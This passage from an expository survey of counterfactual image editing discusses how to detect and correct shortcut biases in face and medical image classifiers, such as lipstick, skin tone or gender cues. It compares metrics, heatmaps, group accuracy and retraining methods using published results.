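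The method with the higher success rate can also produce fewer flips that a second classifier agrees with. Hvilshøj and colleagues used FakeMNIST, a dataset in which coloured pixels in the top left corner determine the label and the digits are irrelevant. A good edit should change only that corner. The autoencoder-guided search flipped 84% of predictions and the plain search 68%, but a second classifier agreed with only 56% of the guided search's successful flips, compared with 88% of the plain search's. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all attempts that produced a flip the second classifier agreed with, which is 47% for the guided search and 60% for the plain one.

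The scale used for pixel values can change which editing method appears better. IM2, a measure of how interpretable an edit is, compares reconstructions by two autoencoders, and lower scores are better. The guided search scored 0.0053 with pixels scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, and the generative network scored 0.0147 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Someone taking these numbers from different papers would prefer the guided search, even though the generative network scored better whenever both used the same scale. IM2 also gave an almost black image a better score than a readable 8, presumably because a nearly empty image is easy to reconstruct.

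Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting FID together with either agreement from a second classifier or their Label Variation Score. This score uses a separate classifier for each attribute and measures how much an edit changes its output. On FakeMNIST, it correctly showed that the generative network had changed the coloured corner and left the digit alone, while the other methods had altered both. On faces, it has the usual weaknesses of attribute scorers.

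The choice of second classifier matters a great deal when looking for shortcuts. If adding lipstick alone makes a biased classifier predict "smiling", an unbiased classifier will not predict the new label, and the edit will count as a failure even though it has found the shortcut. A network trained to imitate the biased classifier is more likely to predict the new label, because it should have learned the same shortcut, but it may also share some of the original's adversarial weaknesses. An edit that exploits a real shortcut should change the imitation's prediction but not the unbiased classifier's. An adversarial pattern that fools only the biased classifier and its imitation would give the same result.

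Judges that are told what a good edit should change have a similar problem. Qiao and colleagues asked the AI model GPT-4o to rate edits partly on whether the changed areas were causally relevant. By that standard, a dark patch on a woman's chin is a mistake even if it is what the age classifier responds to.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues stopped reporting realism and closeness scores. They give most weight to whether retraining with the edits improves accuracy on real photographs, since a meaningless pattern should not teach a classifier to ignore gender. They also publish every edit of 16 randomly chosen faces, including the failures, so readers can see the masks and textures that SCE produces even though its success rate is 96.5%.

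## Does changing the suspected attribute alone change the prediction?

A prediction-flipping edit is made to change the classifier's prediction, and someone then has to work out what changed in the picture. With a single-attribute edit, the researcher instead picks an attribute in advance, such as make-up, changes only that, and records what happens to the prediction. This can check a dependency that a flipping edit may have suggested.

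The invented generator in the previous section always changed make-up and smile together, so its edits were identical for two classifiers even though only one of them used make-up. Changing make-up alone distinguishes them, because only the score of the classifier that uses make-up changes. In that example the score doesn't change enough to flip the prediction, so the researcher has to check the score as well as the label. The test also needs a different editor, one that can change make-up without changing the smile.

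### Lipstick, beards and a smile classifier

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested a smile classifier that they had trained on CelebA and that was right about 89% of the test images. Their generator was a GAN that turns a code of 128 numbers into a face. To find the change in the code that adds lipstick, they:

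1. Trained an encoder to recover the codes of generated faces, then used it to get codes for 800 photographs labelled as showing lipstick and 800 labelled as not showing it.
2. Trained a linear classifier on 80% of these codes to separate the two groups, which gives a flat boundary through the latent space.
3. Took the direction at right angles to that boundary and scaled it to length 1.

If smiles are more common among lipstick wearers than non-wearers, a direction found this way will also add a smile. Denton and colleagues therefore gave both groups the same share of smiling faces and the same share of faces labeled "male" in CelebA.

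They then drew random codes z and measured the average change in the "smiling" score f when the code moved one step along the direction d:

S(d) = average of [ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

Both faces come from the generator, so there is no photograph to reconstruct and no reconstruction error to shift the score. They also counted how often the label flipped. Each percentage below is a share of the faces that started with the first label:

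| Direction | "Smiling" to "not smiling" | "Not smiling" to "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% |

The imbalance between the two directions of flips is more convincing than the size of the rates. If moving the code only disturbed the image, we would expect a fair number of flips both ways. Adding lipstick flipped the prediction to "smiling" for about one in six unsmiling faces and hardly ever flipped it the other way. The result for "young" is weaker because the two rates differ by less than a factor of three.

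The classifier's errors on ordinary test photographs fit this pattern. It wrongly labelled 17.5% of the unsmiling faces with lipstick as smiling, compared with 12.1% of those without. It missed 4.2% of the smiles on faces with lipstick, compared with 11.3% on faces without.

The flip rates are a poor guide to which attribute matters most, because every step has length 1 in the code but can change the image by a different amount. One step may add bright red lipstick, while another adds only a hint of a goatee.

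Denton and colleagues also looked at the edited faces to check that the mouths had not changed. For most directions, the expression stayed nearly the same. The "high cheekbones" direction clearly changed the mouth, so they drew no conclusion from it. The make-up direction sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. Removing a beard flips the prediction for almost as many unsmiling faces (11.8%) as adding make-up does (12.4%), so beard removal could account for part of the make-up result.

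### Why they did not edit gender

Denton and colleagues could have computed a direction for CelebA's "male" label as easily as the other directions, but they chose not to. They recommend that other researchers avoid editing images along "unstable social constructs like gender" and suggest keeping to mostly objective features, such as a beard or make-up.

Their argument is partly ethical. A series of pictures that changes gradually from "female" to "male" treats gender as two opposite categories that anyone can identify from a face, and publishing it risks endorsing the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They also argue that the result would be hard to interpret, because the "male" direction would contain whatever distinguishes the two groups in photographs of celebrities, including hair length, make-up, facial hair and jaw shape. If the smile score changed, nobody could tell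 which of these features had caused it. A beard edit gives a more specific answer, although not all men have beards and not everyone with a beard is a man.

The planted shortcut in the DiVE experiments was gender itself, and a classifier may respond to a combination of features that no single edit reproduces. In that case, testing beards, make-up and hair one at a time could miss most of the effect.

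A later version of the paper adds that the latent space does not model cause and effect. If a step towards "older" also turns the hair grey, or a step towards grey hair also makes the face look older, the generator has learned only that the two go together.

### Skin and hair colour

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, build cause and effect into the editor. Their method, ImageCFGen, needs a causal graph from the researcher and works in three steps:

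1. An encoder takes the photograph and its attribute labels, and produces a code for everything that the labels leave out.
2. The researcher sets one attribute to a new value. The method then updates every attribute that the graph places downstream of it, using relationships estimated from the data.
3. A generator redraws the picture from the old code and the new attributes.

The causal graph for the main CelebA test covers black, blond and brown hair, pale skin and a fringe, each with an arrow only to the image. Making the skin pale therefore updates no other attribute, so the second step has no effect. Dash and colleagues ran a supplementary test in which "young" affects grey hair. They left out the "male" label because people's views of gender are too inconsistent to give an unbiased causal graph.

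The target classifier predicted CelebA's "attractive" label. Dash and colleagues sampled 10,000 test images, made up to seven edits of each, and skipped any edit whose attribute the face already had. They compared each edit with the reconstruction of the same photograph and defined

bias = P("not attractive" becomes "attractive") − P("attractive" becomes "not attractive")

A bias of 1 means that the edit always turns the label to "attractive", and −1 means that it always does the reverse.

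| Edit | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
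| Brighter photograph | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Dash and colleagues treat values above 0.05 as significant, and only the three edits with pale skin exceed that. These edits also change the hair colour, but subtracting the effect of hair colour alone leaves an effect for skin of roughly 0.14 with black hair, 0.12 with brown and 0.09 with blond. These estimates are imprecise because the edits start from slightly different sets of faces.

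Brightening the whole photograph changed more labels than any other edit, but about as many in one direction as in the other. This makes it unlikely that paler faces score higher simply because their pixels are brighter. The measured bias was −0.001 even though nearly a fifth of the labels changed, so a bias near zero does not mean that an edit had little effect.

To correct the bias, Dash and colleagues trained the classifier further with an extra penalty:

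loss = classification loss + λ · (logit of the reconstruction − logit of the edit)²

The penalty is zero when changing the skin and hair colour doesn't change the logit. The bias for black hair with pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and for brown hair with pale skin from 0.154 to 0.012. Accuracy dropped only from 82.6% to 82.3%, so the classifier hardly needed skin colour to match CelebA's labels. However, the same generator produced the edits for both the correction and the measurement, so the corrected classifier might still respond to some feature of real pale skin that the generator doesn't reproduce.

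### Adding and removing a smile

FastDiME can edit an image to flip a classifier's prediction. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* also uses it for the reverse test, which changes a suspected attribute and checks whether the prediction changes. To find out whether an age classifier relies on smiles, the researchers use a separate smile classifier to guide the diffusion model. The edit adds or removes a smile and should leave the person's age unchanged. A mask, recomputed during denoising, restores the parts of the photograph that have changed little. The researchers then compare the age classifier's scores before and after the edit.

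They checked this on three age classifiers with planted shortcuts of different strengths. In the first training set, everyone with one of the two age labels was smiling and nobody with the other was. In the second, the shares were 75% and 25%. In the third, half of each group smiled, which makes the third classifier the control. The last two columns show how far the score for the first age label fell after the edit, so a negative number is a rise:

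| Share smiling in the first age group | AUC, test set with the same bias | AUC, balanced test set | Average absolute change | Fall after removing a smile | Fall after adding a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The strongest shortcut is easy to see. The middle one is close to the control in average absolute change (0.17 against 0.14). But the control's scores fell whether the edit removed or added a smile, which suggests that any edit by this method lowers a face's score by a few points.

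The drop in score caused by editing itself can be separated from the smile's effect. If a smile raises the score by b and editing lowers it by e, then removing a smile lowers the score by b + e and adding one lowers it by e − b. Half the difference between the last two columns is therefore b, and half their sum is e. The smile effects are about 0.32, 0.11 and 0.03 for the three classifiers, and editing lowers the score by between 0.05 and 0.07 for all of them. The calculation assumes that smiling and unsmiling faces respond equally strongly, but it separates the middle classifier from the control much more clearly than the absolute change does.

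Comparing accuracy on different groups of photographs also reveals the strong shortcut here, but it can't always identify the feature responsible. The researchers give the example of chest X-rays in which pacemakers and text markers tend to appear together, so either could cause a gap in performance. Removing the pacemaker but leaving the text marker in place shows whether the pacemaker is responsible.

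The procedure doesn't check that a face's apparent age stays the same. A smile deepens the lines around the eyes, so even an edit that changes only the smile may change how old someone looks. Some of the published examples also change more than the smile.

### From flipping edits to tested hypotheses

In all these tests the researchers chose the attribute themselves. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) chooses it using edits that flip the prediction, combining the two kinds of test in one procedure. The paper applies this procedure to a CelebA classifier that labels faces "old" or "young".

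**Edits.** ACE makes flipping edits of many faces. Each pair of pictures shows something that moved this classifier for this face.

A vision-language model, which can take pictures and text as input, receives the original and edited faces and describes the difference. Its caption might mention deeper forehead lines and a pair of glasses.

A language model receives all the captions and the predictions before and after each edit, then lists recurring features as hypotheses about what the classifier uses. It has no access to the images or the classifier. A single caption is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the prediction flips, the classifier may respond to red things, metal things of a certain colour, or brown things, and only other examples can narrow this down.

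**Correlation filter.** Another vision-language model answers, for each photograph in a test set, whether a proposed feature is visible. Zablocki and colleagues then compute

DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

where c records whether the feature is visible and y is the prediction. H(c) is the uncertainty about c, and I(c; y) is the part of it that disappears once y is known. The value is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the prediction gives the feature away completely. Suppose half of the faces wear glasses. If the classifier labels 80% of those "old" and 20% of the others, DI is 28%. With 70% and 30%, it is only 12%. For CelebA, Zablocki and colleagues tested only features with a DI of at least 15%.

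An image editor adds the suspected attribute to photographs that lack it and removes it from those that have it, and the classifier then labels the edited photographs.

The filter saves work because answering a question about a photograph takes much less computation than editing it. But it can discard a feature that the classifier uses. Zablocki and colleagues also tested a driving classifier with a planted shortcut. The classifier predicted "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles in the left lane. In the first version of the paper, this feature had a DI of 10.3%, below the cut-off for faces, although intervening on it had a strong effect.

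The driving test is still encouraging, because GIFT found the planted attribute without being given a list that contained it. "Dense traffic in left lane" had an effect of 45%, second only to "dense traffic" in general. When language models wrote lists of hypotheses without seeing any edits, they did not include the planted attribute. In an earlier user study, 35% of participants missed it even though they could look at the edits that flipped the prediction.

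The captions also need to describe differences between the two pictures in each pair. On simple scenes of coloured objects, GIFT ranked the classifier's true rule first in 11 of 12 cases, but in only 4 when the captions described the two pictures separately. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, 2025) instead asks a vision-language model for many features typical of the subject, then uses diffusion edits to find the most influential. A long list is less likely to miss a feature, but it is generated without using the classifier under test.

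### The causal concept effect

GIFT's main measure at the last stage is the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues had introduced and used on coloured digits. GIFT applies a signed version to the predicted label. Let M(x) be 1 if the classifier labels the face x "old" and 0 if it labels it "young". For a face without glasses, the individual effect is

M(x with glasses) − M(x)

and for a face with glasses it is

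M(x) − M(x without glasses).

The causal concept effect is the average difference between the predictions with and without the attribute, taken over all the faces. Suppose that adding glasses changes the label of 30 of 100 faces to "old", removing them changes the label of 10 of another 100 to "young", and no other label changes. The effect is (30 + 10) / 200 = 0.20.

Now suppose that adding glasses also turns 6 of the first 100 faces from "old" to "young". The effect drops to (30 − 6 + 10) / 200 = 0.17. Zablocki and colleagues therefore also report an estimate of the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient for the label. This estimate includes only changes in the expected direction, so it stays at 40 / 200 = 0.20. The difference of 0.03 is the share of faces whose label changed in the opposite direction.

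The average effect depends on the share of test faces that already have the attribute. In the first version of the example, adding glasses has an effect of 0.30 and removing them has an effect of 0.10. If 180 of the 200 faces had started without glasses, the average effect for the same classifier would be 0.28. Reporting the two effects separately, as Denton and colleagues did for flips in each direction, avoids this dependence. The bias that Dash and colleagues measured is the causal concept effect for faces that lack the attribute.

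### Glasses and wrinkles

These are some of GIFT's results for the CelebA age classifier:

| Feature | Causal concept effect | Labels changed as expected | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |
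| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and wrinkles around the eyes | 26.8% | 28.9% | 65.6% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 24.6% | 25.4% | 61.4% |

Of all the single features, a receding hairline correlated most strongly with the prediction but had the smallest effect on it. Glasses barely passed the filter but had the largest effect. Lang and colleagues had also found glasses among the main influences on perceived age, using different photographs and a different classifier. Zablocki and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data, where glasses are associated with the "old" label.

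The small effects are uncertain because they may rest on only a few faces. The figures for single features are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test set of 200 faces. If so, 10 faces changed as expected for the hairline and 6 changed the other way, which could easily be chance. For glasses, the counts would be 32 and 9, which would very rarely happen by chance. The first version of the paper reported effects of 6.5% for the hairline and 10.5% for glasses, so the glasses result also changed less between versions.

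Zablocki and colleagues take the low values for single features as a sign that the classifier doesn't rely too much on any one of them. But the values may also be low because the editor drew the wrinkles too faintly, or because counting only changed labels misses smaller influences. If a face has a logit of −1, and glasses and a receding hairline each add 0.6, neither changes the label alone, but together they raise the logit to 0.2 and change the label. Cases like this would explain why the two features have a combined effect of 24.6%, when their separate effects add up to 13.5%.

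Recording the score would reveal such influences without testing every combination. Penzel (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property*, changes a property gradually and tracks the output throughout. The examples include cat-and-dog classifiers, one of them trained only on dark cats and light dogs. Plotting the output against fur colour shows how strongly the colour affects the output and where the prediction flips.

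### When the checking editor makes the same mistake

A test that edits one attribute can mislead if the editor also changes others. Suppose someone uses the invented generator with one control to check whether the classifier with the logit 4s − 2 relies on make-up. The generator gives every face a smile of s = z and make-up of m = 0.3 + 0.5z, so a face at z = 0.3 has make-up of 0.45. The generator can only raise make-up to 0.60 by raising z to 0.6, which also raises the smile to 0.6. The logit goes from −0.8 to 0.4 and the prediction flips. This appears to confirm the make-up shortcut that the flipping edits suggested, but the change in smile caused the flip, because the classifier ignores make-up.

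The two tests agree because both use entangled edits. The first edit made the wrong attribute look responsible, and the second seemed to confirm it. Running the check on more faces would not help, since the same error would occur on all of them. Entangled edits can also hide a real dependency. If an editor smooths the skin whenever it adds glasses, the smoother skin may cancel the effect of the glasses on an age score.

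GIFT partly avoids this by using different editors for the check. ACE's diffusion model for CelebA was trained on celebrity photographs, while the checking editors are versions of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a much broader collection of images. One of them redraws only a masked area, so it can add glasses without changing the hair. But a mask helps little with an attribute such as skin tone, which covers the whole face. Some associations, such as the one between glasses and age, are also probably common in both collections.

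The FastDiME paper acknowledges that an editor may reproduce correlations from its training data and change more than the suspected shortcut. This danger was smaller in the paper's experiment than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers planted the link between smiling and age only in the age classifiers' training sets. When an auditor studies an ordinary CelebA classifier with an editor trained on CelebA, both have learned from the same photographs.

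In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated sets of matched synthetic faces that were meant to differ only in chosen attributes, such as skin tone or hair length. They used human ratings of the faces to find the directions in the generator's latent space that change each attribute, and again to measure what had changed in the finished images. The analysis could then rely on how a face looked to people instead of on the attributes the researchers had tried to produce.

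An invented example shows why the second set of ratings matters. Suppose an edit meant to lighten the skin raises perceived lightness by 1 and perceived make-up by 0.2, and the classifier's score rises by 0.10. Another edit raises perceived make-up by 1 without changing the skin, and the score rises by 0.50. If the effects add up, the 0.2 increase in make-up accounts for 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, which is the whole effect of the first edit, so skin tone contributed nothing. Without the ratings, the first edit would have looked like evidence of a skin-tone bias.

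Balakrishnan and colleagues tested gender classifiers using both their method of matched faces and the usual approach of measuring errors on photographs of different groups. The photographs suggested biases by gender and skin colour, while the matched faces suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The results may differ because people in a set of photographs vary in more than skin colour. If the darker-skinned women in the set more often have short hair, a classifier that treats short hair as male will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores skin colour.

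Ratings can correct only for attributes that observers were asked to rate. If the skin edit had also softened the lighting, and nobody rated the lighting, the lighting's effect would still count as an effect of skin. Observers also have their own associations, and may see a face as younger because of make-up. This matters little for attributes such as hair length. But Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed nearly half the time on some CelebA labels, and averaging several people's ratings would not settle what those attributes are.

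## Do real photographs, heatmaps and retraining agree with the edits?

Both kinds of edit depend on a generator, so they can agree and still be wrong if its flaws affect both. Heatmaps and accuracy on real photographs don't depend on a generator, so they can't repeat its mistakes. Retraining a classifier on edited images does need a generator, but researchers can test the retrained classifier on unedited photographs.

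### Accuracy within groups

A blond-hair classifier that uses gender as a shortcut should do worst on people who don't fit the pattern in its training data, such as blond men. CelebA's "blond" and "male" labels split the photographs into four groups, and group accuracy is the share of correct predictions within one group. Researchers usually report the lowest of the four (worst-group accuracy) and their plain average (average group accuracy). The average gives the few blond men as much weight as the many blond women.

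Sagawa and colleagues used this task to test Group DRO, the training method that concentrates on the group with the largest errors, and several later papers have used it too. Delzer and Bender report that Group DRO did much better than ordinary training on the worst group, but that it needed protection against memorisation. A large network can memorise the few blond men in its training set and still fail on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore penalised large network weights and stopped training early.

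Their smallest groups still had hundreds of training photographs. Delzer and Bender wanted a harder test, closer to the small datasets common in medicine, so they used only 1,000 photographs, 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing between versions of a model). In the symmetric version, 98% of the faces in each class followed the link between hair colour and gender. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the blond faces were women, but the other faces were half men and half women. Ordinary training gave these results:

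| Version | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 92.0% | 80.3% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Asymmetric | 89.0% | 86.9% | 76.2% | 40.6% |

Both networks classified every training photograph correctly, including the exceptions, which they had evidently memorised. The smallest test group, almost certainly the blond men, has 165 photographs, and the 38.2% accuracy corresponds to 63 of them classified correctly. With so few photographs, chance could move that figure by about seven points either way. The other three groups average 84%, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

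The gap shows that the classifier fails on blond men, but not which feature causes the failures. Blond men differ from blond women in make-up, beards, hair length and perhaps hair shade. If their hair is shorter and darker, even a classifier that uses only hair would do worse on them. Changing one feature at a time could help separate their effects. Edits alone may not show how serious such failures are. For example, Cohen and colleagues measured a small relative change for blond hair.

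### Wrong labels in small groups

Group accuracy relies on CelebA's labels for both hair and gender. Delzer and Bender warn that these labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, citing two studies of label quality. In one, by Wu and colleagues, two annotators disagreed about "male" in 23 of 1,000 images. Even a small error rate in a large group can put many mislabeled photographs into a small one.

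Suppose a test set has 150 blond men and 3,000 blond women, and annotators mislabelled 1% of the women as male. The group labelled "blond men" then has 180 people, 30 of them women. A classifier that correctly classifies 40% of the men and 95% of the women has 49% accuracy on this group, so its shortcut looks milder than it is.

Errors in the hair label can create a gap where there is no shortcut. Suppose the same test set also has 8,000 men and 9,000 women who are not blond, and the annotators labelled 0.5% of them "blond". This adds 40 men to the 150 who really are blond, and 45 women to the 3,000. A classifier that always identified hair colour correctly would then score 79% on "blond men" and 99% on "blond women". An auditor can check for this by looking at the misclassified photographs. The worst group in the symmetric version has only 102 of them.

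### Prototypes that looked female

A small gap between groups is even harder to interpret. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built a smile classifier with its own generator. The classifier has a prototype for each class, an average code that the generator can turn into a face, and it assigns a photograph to the class whose prototype is closer to the photograph's code. Both prototypes looked female. The classifier labelled 91.1% of women and 89.9% of men correctly, and the researchers concluded that it had a gender bias.

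The 1.2-point gap is weak support for this. The standard deviation of the men's figure was 1.37 points, so another round of training could easily have closed or reversed the gap.

Two female-looking prototypes also don't imply that the classifier uses gender, because its decision depends on the difference between them. Suppose the smiling prototype scores 0.9 for smile and 0.7 for femininity, and the unsmiling one scores 0.1 and 0.7. They differ only in the smile, so femininity cancels out. Both may look female because of the number of women in the training photographs, and Haselhoff and colleagues mention data imbalance as a possible explanation. Their shortest edits across the decision boundary didn't reveal the gender bias, as we would expect if femininity cancelled out.

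### How relevance propagation makes a heatmap

Heatmaps approach the question from inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the classifier's score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Unit i receives from unit j the amount

R_ij = R_j · z_ij / (sum of all contributions to unit j),

where R_j is the relevance of unit j and z_ij is what unit i contributed to it. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 3, 2 and −1, their sum is 4, and the three units below get 0.45, 0.30 and −0.15. These add up to 0.6 again, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score. A negative share means that the pixel counted against the prediction.

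Delzer and Bender applied this to a smile classifier with a planted shortcut. Every photograph had a watermark in the bottom right corner, usually bolder on smiling faces and fainter on the others. The heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the heatmap showed the mouth as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark as evidence against it. The heatmap could separate the shortcut from the smile here because they are in different parts of the image.

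### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A few heatmaps can look sensible even if the classifier uses a shortcut, because the shortcut may be absent from those photographs. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, looks for groups of similar heatmaps across a whole dataset:

1. Make a heatmap h for every image in a class.
2. Calculate how similar each pair is, for instance with exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a rate set by σ.
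3. Treat the heatmaps as a network of points with stronger links between more similar ones, and use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates.
4. Find clusters in these coordinates, look at the images in each and decide what they have in common.

Delzer and Bender give an example using a simple coloured version of MNIST in which half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clear clusters, one of red zeros and one of white zeros. They conclude that the network recognised the red zeros by colour and the white zeros by shape.

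A control would strengthen this conclusion. Heatmaps for red and white zeros might differ somewhat even for a network that ignores colour, because the inputs are different. Repeating the analysis on a network trained with randomly coloured digits would show how much of the separation comes from the images themselves.

### Where heatmaps fail

A heatmap can't separate a colour or texture from the shape it covers, or lipstick from a smile. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that heatmaps can miss a classifier's response to an object's size or position and cannot highlight something absent. If a classifier labels a man "young" because he has no beard, a heatmap can't highlight the missing beard, but an edit can add one.

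SpRAy can partly avoid the overlap problem by clustering relevance in deeper layers, where lipstick and a smile may activate different units. But in the blond-hair task, Delzer and Bender could not get usable clusters for gender from either version, and the heatmaps often grouped by background colour instead. They suspect that background colour had become linked to hair colour by accident when they selected the 1,000 photographs. If so, the clusters pointed to a shortcut that nobody had planted, but there were no background labels to check this. Changing only the background in a few photographs would have been a simple test.

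SpRAy had difficulty even with the watermark. In the symmetric smile data, 20 of the 1,000 photographs broke the pattern. SpRAy flagged 42 photographs as exceptions, including 13 of those 20. The researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map because automatic clustering almost never worked. They also doubt that someone who didn't know about the shortcut would have found the same clusters.

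### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation directly. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some networks' training images, they planted an artefact such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the artefact, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class associated with the artefact, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. This test is essentially a single-attribute edit with an exact editor.

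They then compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For dog breeds, heatmaps from the network that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88. Heatmaps from the normal network, which did not use the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81 on the same tagged pictures. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses it.

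Two other kinds of explanation had different weaknesses. Concept tests measure how strongly a classifier responds to a concept that the user supplies through example images. They detected the tag and stripes but struggled with the blur, and they cannot test a concept that nobody supplies. Training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a network that relied on the artefact, more of the top-ranked images had it when the test image did too, but a user who doesn't suspect the artefact has no reason to choose such a test image.

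Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for the classifiers that relied on an artefact:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible artefacts | Told about possible artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 3 | 2 |
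| Training-example rankings | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible artefacts and saw concept tests rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations made even unwarned participants more cautious, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3. But uninformed participants who saw training-example rankings also gave the normal classifier a 3, so their caution wasn't specific to the faulty one.

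*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* argues that existing tests of this kind have serious weaknesses, and calls for techniques that make better use of the information in explanations. This is compatible with the user study, since explanations may contain signs of a shortcut that people don't notice.

### Retraining with a teacher

If edits have correctly identified a shortcut, they should also help to remove it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses edits that fool the classifier as new training examples:

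1. Edit each photograph until the classifier's prediction flips. Delzer and Bender used the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer and made four edits per photograph.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether the edited picture still belongs to its original class.
3. If it does, add it to the training data with its original label. If the class really has changed, discard the edit.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset.

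Suppose making the watermark bolder changes a prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling". The teacher still labels the person as not smiling, so the training data gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that had been rare. As such pictures accumulate, the watermark becomes a worse predictor of the label. The edits that the teacher discards would mostly add examples of combinations that are already common.

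The teacher's answers also help decide which version of the retrained classifier to keep. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that the teacher says really changed the class. If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 edits before retraining and 150 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 15% to 75%, which means that flipping the retrained classifier's prediction usually requires changing the smile itself.

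### Five ways to correct a classifier

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods. All four need to know which training photographs have the suspected shortcut:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equally many photographs from each group.
- Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here the researchers used it to train the existing network further.
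- P-ClArC finds the direction inside the network that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes differences between images along it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction, then penalises the network for responding to it.

They used five datasets. In the smile task, the shortcut was the watermark's opacity, and in the blond-hair task it was gender. The synthetic task was to tell whether a small square was bright or dark, with background brightness as the shortcut. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, and their colour differs between hospitals. The fifth dataset shows rat ovarian follicles, whose stage of growth depends on their cell layers but also correlates with their size. Every task except the follicle one had a symmetric and an asymmetric version, with 1,000 images each.

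The table gives the average group accuracy on the test images, in per cent, when the methods that needed group labels had the correct ones:

| Task | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
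| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

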